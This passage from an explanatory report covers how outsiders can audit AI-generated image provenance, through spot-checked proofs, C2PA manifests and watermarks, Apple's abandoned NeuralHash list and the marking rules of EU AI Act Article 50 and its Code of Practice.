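To save computing time, the proof fully checks only 32 of the 1,000 recorded noise values, which are selected using the picture's hash. If 10% of the values were wrong, the check would have about a 3.4% chance (0.9³²) of missing all of them. If only 1% were wrong, the chance would be 72%. The check is therefore likely to expose a fabricated record but could easily miss a few small deviations. Ko and Kim project that producing a receipt takes 17 seconds, while checking the watermark alone takes 0.72 seconds.

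### Finding a record with C2PA

C2PA's soft bindings, introduced in the first section, let a checker find a manifest that a platform has removed. The manifest contains the algorithm's name and the value it produced. The checker computes the value from the picture and queries a repository for manifests that contain it.

C2PA's list of algorithms for this purpose had 53 entries on 16 September 2026, 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. The specification recommends using a listed algorithm but doesn't require it, and it sets no minimum performance. Among the fingerprints, ISCC is the only open standard. The others are proprietary services, except for one cryptographic hash, so an independent auditor would need the vendors' cooperation to recompute most of the listed fingerprints.

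A recovered manifest can be valid and still mislead. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with the model Stable Diffusion XL and watermarked them with PixelSeal. They then signed manifests that described each image as edited in a photo editor and omitted the field that discloses AI generation. The specification allows this omission, so the signatures passed verification even though the watermarks identified the images as AI-generated.

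The team issued its own certificates, so the experiment shows that software accepts such a manifest as intact, but not that a trusted certificate issuer would have approved the signer. A checker should look at who signed a manifest as well as whether the signature is valid.

Nemecek and colleagues propose flagging contradictions between the manifest and the watermark. Their procedure classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that they had compressed, slightly cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. However, nobody had tried to remove the watermarks, and the procedure can't find a contradiction once the watermark is gone. An audit should also compare the log entry, since the same operator may have written both the manifest and the log.

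### When a record is out of date

A match can also lead to a genuine record that no longer applies. A publisher may correct a picture and withdraw the first version, but copies of that version keep their watermark. *Image Watermarking with Memory Across Reissuance* (Li, Nian and colleagues, 2026) points out that no detector can tell from the picture alone that it has been withdrawn, because the picture, the key and the detector are the same before and after the withdrawal, so the result must be the same too. A checker needs a registry entry that the publisher updates.

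Their system stores one such entry for each family of versions. The watermark identifies a picture's family and version, and the entry records which version is current. They tested it on 480 publication histories, each with four successive releases revised by AI image editors. The system classified released pictures as current or superseded with 99.67% accuracy and recognised 94.09% of edits that the publisher had never released. However, ordinary processing during delivery made a picture's version harder to recognise.

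An auditor faces the same problem if an operator replaces its outputs or withdraws approval for some of them. The log should keep the old entries and add new ones with dates. The auditor can then check whether a picture was approved when the system served it, even if its approval status has since changed.

### Apple's proposal and the audit of a hash list

With a scanning service, outsiders want to audit the list of references rather than the outputs. In August 2021, Apple announced that before uploading photographs to iCloud, iPhones would compare them with NeuralHash codes of known child abuse images. Users would not be able to see which pictures the codes came from. Critics feared that a government could have other material, such as political images, added to the list.

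Apple said the list would contain only codes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different jurisdictions. It also planned to publish a hash of the encrypted list, so users could confirm that their phones had the same list as everyone else's. The hash would have exposed a special list for one person or country, but not an improper entry in the common list. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

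Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed cryptographic protocols for some of the missing checks. One lets outside organisations certify that they approved the list without publishing it. Another lets the service prove that a particular lawful picture, such as a well-known protest photograph, is not on the list. A third ensures that users eventually learn of false matches.

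The proofs still depend on the judgement of the organisations that approve the list. If a service also accepts close codes, a proof that a picture's code is absent from the list doesn't rule out a match unless it covers every code within the threshold. The protocols also can't correct weaknesses in the hash function. If an attacker alters an innocent picture to have the same code as a properly listed image, the picture will falsely match even though the list is correct.

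### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market from that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply (law firm William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Infostart, *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket*, 2026).

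A missing mark does not prove a violation. Geekweek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* (2026) reports that the marking rule exempts material generated before 2 August 2026, source code, and tools that only assist with standard editing. Someone may also have removed the mark after the system delivered the file.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, describes how providers can comply. As long as no single technique meets all four requirements, signatories must mark images, audio and video with at least two layers: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The metadata must also be time-stamped where the system has access to the time. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short text doesn't need one.

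Fingerprinting and logging are optional under the final Code, so a provider can follow it without keeping any log that an auditor could compare outputs with. The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) that the first draft had required them "where necessary". According to another law firm, PLMJ, fingerprinting is more suitable for audio and visual content under the final Code, logging is more suitable for text, and neither is sufficient by itself. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, says that each requires a registry database.

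The Code has a separate measure on robustness, but there are no recognised benchmarks yet for judging compliance. Until there are, signatories may rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities can review. These test reports are most useful to an auditor if they give the false-match rate, the alterations tested and the attacker's access, as described earlier for fingerprints. The wording "as far as technically feasible" means that a successful removal attack does not by itself show that a provider broke the law.

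The Code also requires providers to offer a tool that detects their marks. Freshfields reports that regulators, journalists, independent researchers and others get free access with no limits on volume. By 2 February 2027, providers must also make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that a checker does not have to try every company's tool. An auditor can use this access to measure how often marks survive, but not to identify outputs that the operator never marked or recorded.

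Article 50 is binding, but the Code is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories of the section for providers on 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Providers that choose another approach have to show that it meets the legal requirements, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Neither Article 50(2) nor the Code requires a committed log with exact hashes and fingerprints, so an auditor who needs one has to secure it by contract or under some other rule.
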